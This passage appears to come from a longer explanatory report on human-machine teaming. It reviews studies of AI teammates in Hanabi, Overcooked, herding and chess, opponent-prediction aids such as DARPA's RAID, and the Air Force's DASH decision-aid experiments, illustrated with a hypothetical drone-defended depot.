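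Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a card game without an opponent. The players build stacks of cards in the right order and share a score of up to 25. All players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out every card of one colour. Good players use conventions to convey more than a hint's literal content. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that when learning agents from separate training runs were paired, they scored only slightly more than zero.

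In theory, private conventions do no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because every saddle-point strategy guarantees the same minimum expected payoff against any opponent. But in a team game, two strategies that each work perfectly with their own partner can fail when paired with each other. A program's success at chess is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do as a teammate.

In self-play, a program also learns to work with partners as fast and skilled as itself. A drone may learn to leave a gap because its copy always closes it at once, but an operator who needs two seconds to react will leave that gap open.

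### Other ways to make a teammate

A designer can base a machine teammate's rules on what people do. For *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task*, bin Kamruddin, Sandison and colleagues (2024) recorded people herding virtual cows into a pen. People tended to start with the cow closest to them in angle, as measured from the pen, and then move to the next closest. If two cows were nearly in line with the pen, they went to the farther one first and collected the nearer one on the way back. These rules correctly predicted the order in which people collected the cows in about 79% of trials with three cows. An operator can learn rules like these in a minute, but they cover only situations like the ones the designer studied.

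Another method is to train the machine with human partners, but self-play takes millions of games, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) points out that developers rarely have that much access to people. They use stand-ins instead, such as programs that imitate recorded human play or follow human-like rules. The machine may then learn to play well only with the stand-in. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained learning agents with rule-based partners inspired by human play. Most of the agents played well only with the partners they had trained with, although training with one of the partners produced a much more general policy.

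Training with varied partners makes it harder for the machine to rely on any single convention. In fictitious co-play, the machine trains with a population of programs that differ in their starting conditions, design and experience, including some that have barely learned the game. The designer can also search for partners the machine does badly with and add them to the population. But a partner in a team game can always ruin the result, so an unrestricted search would produce partners that make the team lose whatever the machine does, and training with them would teach the machine to work alone. One sensible limit is to admit only partners that do well with at least one other player.

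Some training methods, such as Other-Play, are designed to discourage arbitrary conventions. For the two drones, Other-Play would randomly swap left and right dips between them during training, so that no code based on dips could beat guessing. The first drone would then do better to use a signal that needs no code, such as flying towards the north gate. In off-belief learning, the lowest-level agent uses only the facts of the game and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. Each higher-level agent assumes that its partner plays like the level below.

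Finally, people can inspect the machine's policy and change it themselves. This requires a policy they can read, which rules out an ordinary neural network.

### Hanabi with people

Pairs of people on one online Hanabi platform averaged 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, while the best rule-based agent of the time averaged 15 with human partners. The 17-point average may not be a fair measure of human skill, because people in online Hanabi rooms often abandon a game once they can no longer get a perfect score.

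*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a learned agent would do better than a rule-based one by having people play a series of games with each. Participants didn't know which was which. The learned agent had set a record for games between programs that had never played together, so the researchers expected it to score higher and be more popular. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, the scores didn't differ significantly, and all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner, which one called "dumb but workable". Strange moves hurt people's opinion of the learned agent the most, especially when they brought no visible benefit. Most participants considered themselves Hanabi experts, and they gave up on the learned agent more often than the others did.

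The study had only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't show whether people disliked learned partners in general or just the one tested. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, therefore tested eight agents with 241 people. They first had the agents play with each other and measured their behavior. Each participant then played four games with each of two agents, again without knowing which agents they were, and rated both on teamwork. The first game with each agent was a warm-up.

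| Agent | How it works | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with other programs | Teamwork rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | Learned, with few hidden conventions | 24.2 | 13.5 | Among the highest |
| Other-Play | Learned, with symmetric labels swapped | 23.9 | 16.4 | Low |
| Any-Play | Learned, with varied partners | 23.1 | 16.1 | Low |
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules and common human conventions | 23.3 | 10.4 | About the same as Other-Play |

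People can thus prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. The contrast between SmartBot and Other-Play was also much weaker than the unanimous 2021 verdict suggested. The two agents that did best with unfamiliar programs were unpopular with people, which is a problem for developers who test with unfamiliar programs instead of people.

People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. With an agent that moved at random excluded, ratings had a correlation of 0.20 with score, 0.30 with the variety of the agent's actions, and 0.33 with a measure of how closely the partners' successive moves were linked. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Siu and colleagues suspect that people like variety in Hanabi because an agent that did the same thing every turn would play terribly, and they doubt that variety would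 help in, say, a factory.

People reacted strongly to moves that looked plainly wrong. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% concerned a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable. The researchers also estimate that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it discarded a card it could identify as playable in an additional 1% of its moves. That estimate goes well beyond the data, because in games between programs only the random agent did this in more than about 0.5% of moves.

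A correct move can look like a mistake. For example, a drone that aims ahead of the intruder, like the pursuer in the open chase, may seem to be turning away, and an operator who doesn't know why could conclude that it is broken.

### Partners that people can edit or control

In the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as they can. The game has no opponent either, but the players act at the same time and get in each other's way, much like drones in a small area.

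*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) begins with a demonstration in a ring-shaped kitchen, where a person put ingredients on the middle counter for the machine to pick up. The machine came from earlier work and had trained with models of people, but its training had apparently not covered this plan. It froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the person adapted to the machine and both carried their own ingredients around the ring, the team scored 40.

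Their experiment used two other kitchens. In the first, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the second, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more and were easier to make together. The 50 participants were in five groups of ten, each with a different kind of partner, and played four rounds in each kitchen. Four of the groups had a partner whose policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action such as "get an onion".

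| Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The participant changed the questions and actions |
| Self-adjusting tree | The software retrained on the participant's play for five minutes, then showed the new tree |
| Visible tree | The participant looked at the tree |
| Hidden tree | Nothing |
| Neural network trained by fictitious co-play | Nothing |

In the first kitchen, teams with the neural network reached significantly higher best scores than all four tree groups, although several people who edited their partner did better in the last two rounds than anyone with the network. In the second kitchen, the network's lead over the editable tree was no longer significant, and the editable tree did better than the visible and hidden ones. Only the groups with editable and self-adjusting trees improved significantly over the four rounds there. Seeing the tree without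 being able to change it did not raise scores.

In the second kitchen, people editing a tree started with a weaker teammate, a handicap unrelated to the tree's readability. The tree averaged 171 points with its training partner, while the network averaged 295. Ratings of the editor's usability varied widely, with a mean of 58 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 28. People who already knew decision trees improved more in the second kitchen.

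No group came close to the score of a simple collaborative plan in the second kitchen. Paleja and colleagues programmed two cooks to share ingredients, and the pair scored 408, while two programmed cooks working separately scored 306. They conclude that current training methods fail to produce good teamwork. They suggest that fictitious co-play, in which roughly a third of the training partners act at random, teaches a machine to work on its own. But both cooks in the 408-point pair were programs following the same plan, so the result doesn't show how a person would score alongside one of them.

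Editing a tree takes time and some skill. A few adjustable settings may be enough, as McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) found in *Controllable Complementarity*. They trained a single *Overcooked* program while constantly changing its rewards for delivering dishes, filling pots and plating soup. The program learned to adjust its behavior to the current reward settings. Its training partners varied in the same way, so it practiced with many styles of play.

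In the first experiment, 59 people compared this program with one trained by ordinary self-play, without access to the settings. Teams with the varied program delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in those four. In the fifth, one cook has to do all the tasks that the settings affect, so changing the settings gave the other cook's policy little useful variety.

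In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the program. They could choose the settings of one version, see but not change the settings of another, and neither see nor change those of the third. After allowing for the score, participants rated the version they could control 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable, on a 21-step scale, than the version with hidden settings. An extra delivered dish raised these ratings by about 1.25 and 1.23 steps, slightly less than control did. Showing the settings without letting people change them made the partner seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. When a partner seemed to ignore its settings, people minded more if they had chosen the settings themselves.

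Many participants also gave up some performance for predictability. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although different settings would have done as well or better on average. The equivalent at the depot would be a dial between chasing and screening. The operator could use it to show the drone what they want, and would know what to expect from it. But they might leave the dial at an extreme because a drone that only screens is easy to predict, which would also make it easier for an intruder to predict.

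### Herding

Herding is more like pursuit than cards or cooking are. Herders must steer targets that move away from them, and they succeed by cutting off escape routes. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* compares how pairs of people encircle a herd with how some animals hunt together.

Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Human social motor solutions for human–machine interaction in dynamical task contexts*, built a machine partner for a herding game from a mathematical model of how people move in it. Teams of one person and the machine herded virtual sheep as well as teams of two people did, and most participants paired with the machine didn't realise their partner was a machine. Moving like a person therefore didn't make the team perform worse, at least in a game that pairs of people already play well.

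That experiment didn't compare the human-like herder with a machine trained by self-play. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 62 students, who each herded three to five virtual cows with one of three machine partners. All the partners steered in the same human-like way and differed only in how they chose the next cow. The first used the rules from the earlier study, adapted for two herders. The second learned by self-play over 150 million steps of simulated play, and the third trained for just as long with the rule-based herder as its partner. Training rewarded the two learned partners for penning cows quickly and keeping them penned, but not for choosing cows as a person would.

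The researchers then scored how closely each partner's behaviour matched that of human pairs, from 0 to 1. The rule-based herder came closest. Its routes overlapped with typical human routes by 0.07 more than those of the herder trained with a human-like partner, and by 0.12 more than those of the self-play herder. The gaps in choice of cow were smaller, and were largest with five cows, at 0.03 and 0.06 respectively.

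The rules came from watching people, so it's unsurprising that the rule-based herder won on this measure. The human participants' behaviour is more informative, and it hardly depended on their partner. Their routes didn't differ between the groups, and their choices differed only with five cows, where participants with the rule-based herder behaved more like human pairs than participants whose herder had trained with the rule-based one. People seem to have adapted to all three partners. The comparison didn't cover which partner they liked or which team finished faster, so it gives designers no reason to reject self-play on performance.

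The cows are also much easier to deal with than an intruder. They stand still until a herder comes within 10 metres and then move away, and they never learn the herder's rules.

### Chess with a weak partner and a strong opponent

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested teammates in chess games against an opponent who plays to win. Each side had a strong engine and a weak one. The strong engine was usually Leela, which learned by self-play and plays far better than people. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players and in most tests played like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of an online chess site.

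They used two kinds of game. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate moves, and the teammates can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play for fun, the strong engine is the brain and names a type of piece, and the weak one is the hand and decides which piece of that type to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks a weaker move if it suits his partner better.

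A hypothetical example shows why that makes sense in the tag-team game. Suppose one move gives the team a 70% chance of winning if the strong engine plays next, but only 30% if the weak one does, because the follow-up is hard to find. A quieter move gives 62% with the strong engine and 54% with the weak one. An engine that expects to play every move itself picks the first move. But if a fair coin decides which engine plays next, the first move gives an average winning chance of 50%, and the quieter move gives 58%.

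Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take the partner into account. The first, which they call the expector, considers the next two moves on the board using models of the other players. The second looks ahead using Maia's predictions and evaluations. The third is a version of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams.

All three beat teams led by Leela in both kinds of game. The expector did best in the tag-team version, where its team took 66.5% of the points, although it took only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The engine that looks ahead with Maia's predictions took about 60% in hand and brain, but scored less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess. Maia lost to the Leela team when it took the strong engine's place, so being weak wasn't the reason for this success.

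The expector's advantage came from its effect on the weak players. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while the identical partner on Leela's team lost 4.21. The expector therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner.

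Part of that improvement came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. A depot team can't count on this, because a lone intruder has no weak teammate to trick. The expector also helped its own partner directly, and that benefit should carry over better to the depot. The engine with extra training showed no immediate benefit to its partner's next move, so playing well in a mixed team doesn't always mean helping the teammate.

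An engine that works well with one partner can fail with another. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with models of 23 individual players, but gave it only a generic model of someone at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly in 18 of the 23 cases. Engines designed for a stronger version of Maia also worked with the weaker one, but the reverse wasn't always true, probably because traps meant for a beginner backfire against a better player. Engines trained for Maia lost when their partner was as strong as Maia but had a very different style. A designer therefore needs to know how the operators play as well as how good they are.

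These games had no human players, and the opponents, although strong, didn't change their play after losing. The evaluation method is still useful for the depot. The designer could switch off a drone's autonomy at random moments in a trial and let the operator take over. A drone would fail this test if it did well by itself but kept handing over positions that only another machine could hold.

### When the stronger teammate is less popular

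The experiments contain less evidence of a conflict between winning and being liked than their reputation suggests. In the 2021 Hanabi study, the unpopular partner didn't score significantly better than the popular one. In McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, people preferred the partner with whom they delivered more dishes, and in Paleja and colleagues' study, participants generally rated better-performing partners more highly. In the 2025 Hanabi study, however, liking and performance were only weakly correlated, so the better-liked partner isn't always the better performer.

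If a team does have to choose, it matters whether dislike changes what the operator does. Suppose an unpopular drone stops 90% of intruders while it is on and a popular one stops 80%. Without either, the team stops 50%. If the operator switches the unpopular drone off on a share *s* of nights and always leaves the popular one on, the unpopular drone stops

0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* = 0.9 − 0.4*s*

of intruders. It is the better choice only if the operator switches it off on fewer than a quarter of nights. A trial in which participants have to keep their partner can't measure *s*, so the designer should let operators switch the drone off and count how often they do. The operators in the trial should also be experienced, given how readily the Hanabi experts gave up. A questionnaire can add reasons to the count. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two scales for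 this purpose, based partly on 94 people who played Hanabi with a human, a rule-based and a learned partner.

The designer can also try to make the stronger drone more acceptable. One way is to remove odd-looking manoeuvres that gain little. With the numbers above, the designer could give up as much as 10 percentage points of performance and still match the popular drone, as long as operators then left the drone on. Another way is to give the operator a control that the drone reliably obeys. Explanations are less certain to help. After the 2021 study, Lincoln Laboratory researcher Ross Allen expected people to accept strange moves if the machine could explain them, but looking at the partner's decision tree in *Overcooked* didn't raise scores.

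Some odd-looking moves are worth keeping because the intruder doesn't expect them, provided the operator's screen shows them in advance. But an intruder can also exploit the operator's dislike of the machine. Siu and colleagues warn that somebody could use their findings to produce capable agents that users reject. An intruder could get the same result without changing the software. If walking in circles near the treeline makes the drone fly back and forth for no visible reason, the intruder can walk there every evening until the operator switches the drone off.

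## Building aids that predict the opponent, propose moves or rehearse them

Even when the depot's operators are happy to leave their drones switched on, they still have to decide where to send a spare drone, whether the noise at the north fence is a decoy, and when to call the guards. A decision aid can predict what the intruder will do, propose a response, or let the operators rehearse a plan.

| Aid | What it needs | How it computes its output | What the operator sees |
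|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Current positions, the intruder's recent track and a model of the intruder | Estimates how likely each of the intruder's next moves is | A stretch of fence marked "70%" |
| Proposal | All of the above, plus the team's goals and possible moves | Searches for the team's best reply to the likely moves | A suggested position for each drone |
| Rehearsal | A plan from the operator and a simulator that includes a model of the intruder | Plays the plan out against the simulated intruder | How each practice run ended and how long it took |

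All three kinds of aid depend on a model of the opponent, but the model's mistakes are easier to notice in some than in others. If an aid wrongly predicts where an opponent will be along a fence, the operator can look at the marked stretch and find nobody there. The same mistake is harder to notice when the aid proposes where to position the defenders, because the positions still look sensible. In a rehearsal, the mistake can make a bad plan succeed every time.

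### Predicting a chaser's next move

In *Providing Predictions of Adversary Movements in a Gridworld Environment*, Coady, Dysart and colleagues (2023) tested prediction in a chase on an 11 × 11 grid with up to four barriers. A runner tries to reach any of four targets within 31 moves without being caught by a software-controlled chaser. This reverses the roles at the depot, where the team does the chasing. The runner was a program in one condition and a person in another. In a third, a person and a program ran as a team from the same chaser.

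The predictions came from a neural network trained on a sample drawn from 350,000 simulated games between the chaser and a runner. At each step, the network received a stack of grids showing the barriers, the targets, the players and up to ten of the chaser's earlier positions. It returned a probability for each of the chaser's four possible moves. In games it hadn't trained on, its top choice was correct 83% of the time when it received only the current position, and 93% when it also received ten earlier ones.

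The program used these probabilities to set a penalty for each move. An ordinary move had a penalty of 0.01, and a move onto the chaser's square had a penalty of 1. The penalty for moving to a square beside the chaser was 0.01 plus the probability that the chaser was about to go there. If the network gave an 80% chance that the chaser would move up, the square above the chaser had a penalty of 0.81, and the program could usually find a route with a lower total penalty. The people saw the predicted move beside a picture of the grid.

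| Runner | Success without predictions | Success with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 73.5% | 89.4% |
| Person alone | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Person and program | 84.1% | 95.0% |

The program's results come from 160,000 simulated games in each condition, but the results involving people come from four pilot subjects. These subjects succeeded almost every time without help, so predictions could hardly improve their score. Coady and colleagues attribute the team's gain to its program, which the chaser caught less often.

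The program's own gain probably overstates the value of prediction. Without predictions, the program had no information about the chaser, not even its position. The version with predictions also avoided the chaser's current square, so some of the improvement came from knowing where the chaser was. A fairer comparison would use a program that knows the chaser's position and keeps its distance but makes no predictions. The people could see the chaser in both conditions, and the predictions made almost no difference to them.

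#### Why the team did worse than a person alone

Without predictions, the four people's success rate fell from 96.7% when they played alone to 84.1% when they teamed with the program. With predictions, the gap was only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few players.

The rules explain much of this. The chaser won as soon as it caught either teammate, so a person could play perfectly and still lose because the program had blundered. As a rough estimate, if the person and the program played separate games and both had to succeed, they would do so 0.967 × 0.735 = 71% of the time. If one success were enough, the figure would be 99%. The team's 84% lies between the two because either teammate could win for both by reaching a target, and the only chaser couldn't pursue two runners in different directions.

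The same program might have helped the team as a decoy if the rules had required the chaser to catch both runners. The value of a machine teammate therefore depends partly on how the game ends. The depot combines both situations. Losing one drone doesn't end the night, so the operator can risk it as a decoy. But the intruder needs only one gap, and a drone that is easy to lure away can leave one however well the operator plays.

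### Where opponent models come from and how they fail

The network in the gridworld learned from simulated games. Coady and colleagues also describe models that infer the opponent's goal from its path so far, as the observer did after watching a drone's first 10 metres. Others store earlier situations and predict that the opponent will act as it did in similar ones. Some of these models can also predict the moves of a player who acts on a false belief, such as an intruder who thinks the south gate is empty when a drone is hiding there.

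A model can also use the paths of many different people or vehicles. Coady and colleagues did this with nine days of position reports from about 230,000 ships. They divided the sea into squares of 5 by 5 kilometres and looked for earlier ships that had passed through the same sequence of squares as a given ship. They then predicted that it would go where those ships had gone. The predicted next square was correct 73% of the time when the match covered one earlier square, and more than 90% when it covered 30. But requiring a longer match leaves fewer earlier ships to learn from, and a depot with a log of ten nights would soon have no matches.

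The ships weren't trying to defeat the prediction either. Some captains transmit false positions to hide smuggling or illegal fishing, and those are the ships a coast guard would most want to predict. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Research Laboratory, in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, cite a description of battlefield data as "dinky, dirty, dynamic, and deceptive". More data helps when there is too little, but it can make the deception worse if the opponent supplied it.

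#### Accuracy on paper and in play

A model's accuracy at predicting one move is a poor guide to its accuracy over longer forecasts. If it is right 93% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). Accuracy of 93% on the next move may be enough for dodging a chaser on the next square, but not for deciding where to send a drone that needs a minute to get there.

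The test opponent may also be unusually predictable. The gridworld chaser always took the shortest route to its prey and never planned ahead, so the network had to learn only one fixed rule. In another simulation, the adversary followed a straight line. A vehicle that could track the approaching adversary and adjust its own speed escaped in all 100 runs, compared with 63 when its speed changes were small and random.

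Coady and colleagues had both sides reason about each other at different levels, using the level-k scheme, and the runner scored lower when it overestimated or underestimated the chaser's level. Scores ran from −1, when the chaser always won, to 1, when the runner always won. A level-4 runner scored 0.95 against a level-3 chaser but only 0.02 against a level-1 chaser, which it overestimated. A level-2 runner scored 0.61 against a level-1 chaser but −0.07 against a level-3 chaser, which it underestimated. They recommend finding out the opponent's level and playing one level higher. A designer who can't do that reliably might prefer the level-1 runner, which averaged at least 0.30 against each of the five levels tested.

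The earlier game with one drone and two gates shows how accurate a prediction must be before the team should act on it. Playing the safe odds there loses an average of 2/3 a night. Suppose instead that the drone always goes to the predicted gate, and the prediction is right with probability *a*, whichever gate the intruder has chosen. The team then loses 2(1 − *a*) on average when the intruder goes north and 1 − *a* when the intruder goes south. Following the prediction beats the safe odds against either choice if

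2(1 − *a*) < 2/3,

which means that *a* must be above 2/3. At 93% accuracy, the average loss would be at most 0.14.

But the intruder can also choose when to come. If the software is right 93% of the time overall but only 40% of the time in drizzle at dusk, an intruder who knows this will come in those conditions, and the average loss at the north gate will rise to 1.2. The designer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each condition an intruder could recognise, and switch to the safe odds wherever accuracy is below 2/3.

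### Predictions and proposals in DARPA's wargames

In 2005, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested an aid against people who were trying to beat it. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports results from the first phase of the program, called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). In a simulated city, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 teams of insurgents. The commander might have to defend a group of buildings or rescue a downed aircrew. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked.

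RAID needed a three-dimensional map that included doors and windows, data on weapons and vehicles, models of tactics, the commander's priorities and the position of every team. It then worked in several ways at once:

- One component linked each enemy team's behaviour to probable emotions and goals, and simulated many possible continuations.
- Another searched through moves and countermoves for both sides, using rules of thumb to keep the number of sequences manageable.
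- A third looked for feints by weighing what a deception would cost the enemy against what it would gain if it worked.

The commander saw an animated map of the next half hour, with the enemy's predicted moves in red, the recommended moves in blue and the likely firefights marked. A new prediction took two minutes on average and at most five.

The software produced recommendations as a by-product, because it had to assume what the commander would do in order to predict how the enemy would respond. If the commander does something else, the red lines show responses to a plan that nobody is carrying out. Such an aid should therefore recalculate when the team departs from the assumed plan, or at least mark the prediction as out of date.

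#### Software against a staff of four

The same commander played each scenario twice, once with RAID and once with four human experts who provided the same kinds of predictions and advice. The two games were several days apart, and the RAID game sometimes came first. The organisers didn't tell the insurgent players which kind of help the commander had, and in interviews afterwards the players said they couldn't tell.

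The score combined mission progress, enemy losses, and the avoidance of friendly and civilian casualties. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games. In the second experiment, which had nine pairs, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the experts, a difference that could be due to chance with so few games.

RAID's advantage was larger on some of the intermediate tasks. On average, the experts' predictions of enemy locations were off by about twice as much as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the experts did. It detected four of the nine feints the insurgent players attempted, and the experts detected three.

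The battle score thus differed only slightly, even though the location error was halved. The experts' predictions may already have been good enough for many decisions, just as an error of 50 metres may not matter when the depot team chooses between distant gates. The commanders credited both the more accurate predictions and the detailed recommendations, which helped them time and coordinate their moves. Because RAID always supplied the two together, we can't tell from the experiments how much each contributed.

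#### What the commanders and their opponents knew

Ownby and Kott required the commanders to follow RAID's general recommendations and deviate only as needed to carry them out, so that the scores would reflect the software's output. The experiments therefore tested how well the software's plans worked when people executed them. They didn't fully test RAID as a decision aid, because commanders who were free to reject its recommendations might have rejected the bad ones or the good ones.

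The experiment also didn't test a commander who had neither the software nor the experts. A commander at this level wouldn't normally have such a staff, as Ownby and Kott point out, so software that only matches four experts could still be valuable. But the scores don't show how much better the software is than no help.

Both sides also knew the location, strength and movement of every team throughout, as in chess. Teams couldn't hide, so feints were the only deception the deception component could find. At the depot, the hardest problem is often an intruder the cameras can't see.

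In one game, RAID labelled an enemy team on the commander's flank as cowardly, so the commander pushed on without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had assigned emotions to some of the insurgent teams, and the players acted them out to give the software something to detect. An opponent who knew what the software looked for could exploit it by having a team act frightened until the commander turned away.

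DARPA planned to make the problem harder in two later phases. In the second, each side would start with only about a quarter of the information about the other's forces and would have limited sensors and communication delays. RAID would have to predict 60 minutes ahead, and active-duty soldiers would serve as the human staff. The third phase would extend the horizon to five hours and connect RAID to the Army's intelligence system. Ownby and Kott wrote while the second phase was still in development, so their results cover only the version with full information.

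### Rehearsing a pursuit

Operators can use software to try out their own plans instead of having it choose one for them. In a University of Maryland study by Sachidanandam, Honarvar and colleagues (2025), *Decision-Making Aid for Human-Machine Teaming in Multiplayer Pursuit-Evasion Games*, operators directed a team of pursuers by picking formations and basic movements from a library. The goals ranged from capturing an evader to steering it towards or away from part of the area. Before deploying a plan on real hardware, operators could use the interface to practise in simulation, compare strategies and examine the risks of running out of time.

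Operators found the interface useful for making decisions, according to surveys and other measures, but the number of practice trials had no significant effect on their performance. Sachidanandam and colleagues think the results suggest that a decision aid could improve command of human-machine teams. They may be right, but people can find practice useful without performing better, and a lack of change in performance with more practice isn't evidence that the practice helped.

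One possible explanation is that the operators learned everything the simulator could teach in one or two practice runs, in which case the aid worked quickly. The library may also have been so easy to use that they chose well from the start. Or they may have needed more than a few practice runs to see which tactic was better.

Chance alone can make a short rehearsal misleading. Suppose one tactic stops the intruder 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the operator tries each five times. The better tactic will do better in only 64% of such rehearsals, tie in 20% and do worse in 16%. An aid could therefore run each tactic a few hundred times in the background and show the operator the success rates. The operator could then use the live practice runs to learn how each tactic looks and when it starts to go wrong.

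Extra runs don't correct a bad model of the opponent, though. If the simulated intruder always retreats from the nearest drone, sending a drone west of him will drive him east every time, and a thousand runs will only make the operator more confident in the plan. A real intruder may work out that the drone won't touch him and walk underneath it. The designer can include several kinds of simulated intruder and favour plans that do reasonably well against all of them. Having a colleague play the intruder now and then would also help, since a person can look for a weakness that nobody put into the simulator.

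A study could separate these explanations by comparing operators who rehearse and operators who don't. It could also change the evader's behaviour between the rehearsal and the game to see whether practice still helps.

### Faster options and better options in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing newer aids in a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), where software developers build tools alongside the officers who direct air battles. The figures below come from official accounts. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) covers the first event, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers the second, and DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* covers the third.

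| Event in 2025 | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions are possible and permissible | Teams with software decided seven times as fast; software produced three times as many valid solutions | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | Accuracy about the same as people's |
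| DASH 3, September | Put together complete courses of action | Under one minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's options viable, compared with 48% of people's |

The first two events showed a clear gain in speed and volume but none in accuracy. The gain in speed at DASH 1 may be partly due to practice, because the officers worked through a scenario without the tools first and then a similar one with them.

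A tool that proposes more options also gives people more to check. At DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool at the event produced valid solutions 70% of the time. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a person who spent 10 seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes to find them. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told reporters that some plans left out necessary factors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports, for example, that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

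Reports of the speed-up also differ. The magazine gives 10 seconds for the software and 16 minutes for a person, which makes the software 96 times faster, while Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it was about 400 times faster. Both figures cover generating the plans and exclude the time somebody needs to check the plans.

#### The 97% result

DASH 3 is the only one of the three with a large reported gain in quality. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, qualified that result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He said the 97% came from the best of several tools, and that its developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form their software could use.

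The people faced problems outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the tasks included investigating an unusual radio signal and protecting a disabled ship. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to remember and an hour to solve the problems, under deliberate pressure. The 48% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would plan a mission they know well. It suggests that an aid is most useful when the situation is new, somebody has prepared the data, and there are too many details to remember.

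The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. If a tool had repeated the mistake about clouds from DASH 2, it might therefore have gone unnoticed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the project's model.

Even a fully viable plan may lose to an enemy who expects it. If a tool always ranks the shortest safe route first, an opponent with a similar tool can wait along that route. A wargame against human opponents, like RAID's, can measure this weakness, but the percentage of viable plans doesn't.

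#### The experiments in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the three earlier events in a larger one called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes an officer who said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. By then the team had had a week's practice, and the developers, who sat behind the users, had been improving the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed much faster decisions, but that the data analysis was unfinished.

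In September 2026, the Air Force reported on a DASH event in which a Space Force officer led a crew of Air Force battle managers. Researchers collected workload data at the event, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said a well-designed human-machine team could free up some of an operator's mental capacity.

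Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* reports that Frost had earlier predicted that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. Testing for this result, called complementarity, requires scores for people, the software and both together on the same problems. The 97% and 48% from DASH 3 are scores for the software and people separately. A team that started from the best tool's options would have to beat 97% to show complementarity on that measure. In the gridworld study, which had all three scores, the team did worse than people alone.

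### Language models as advisers

RAID couldn't read written reports, so it needed every position and strength in a machine-readable format. An adviser built on a language model can read the commander's written orders and a briefing as they are, and reply with several courses of action in ordinary language. That makes it easier to set up and to question. But it composes its reply from patterns in its training data and the briefing, so unless the designer connects it to a solver or a simulator, its plan has no guarantee like that of a saddle point, even if its explanation is convincing.

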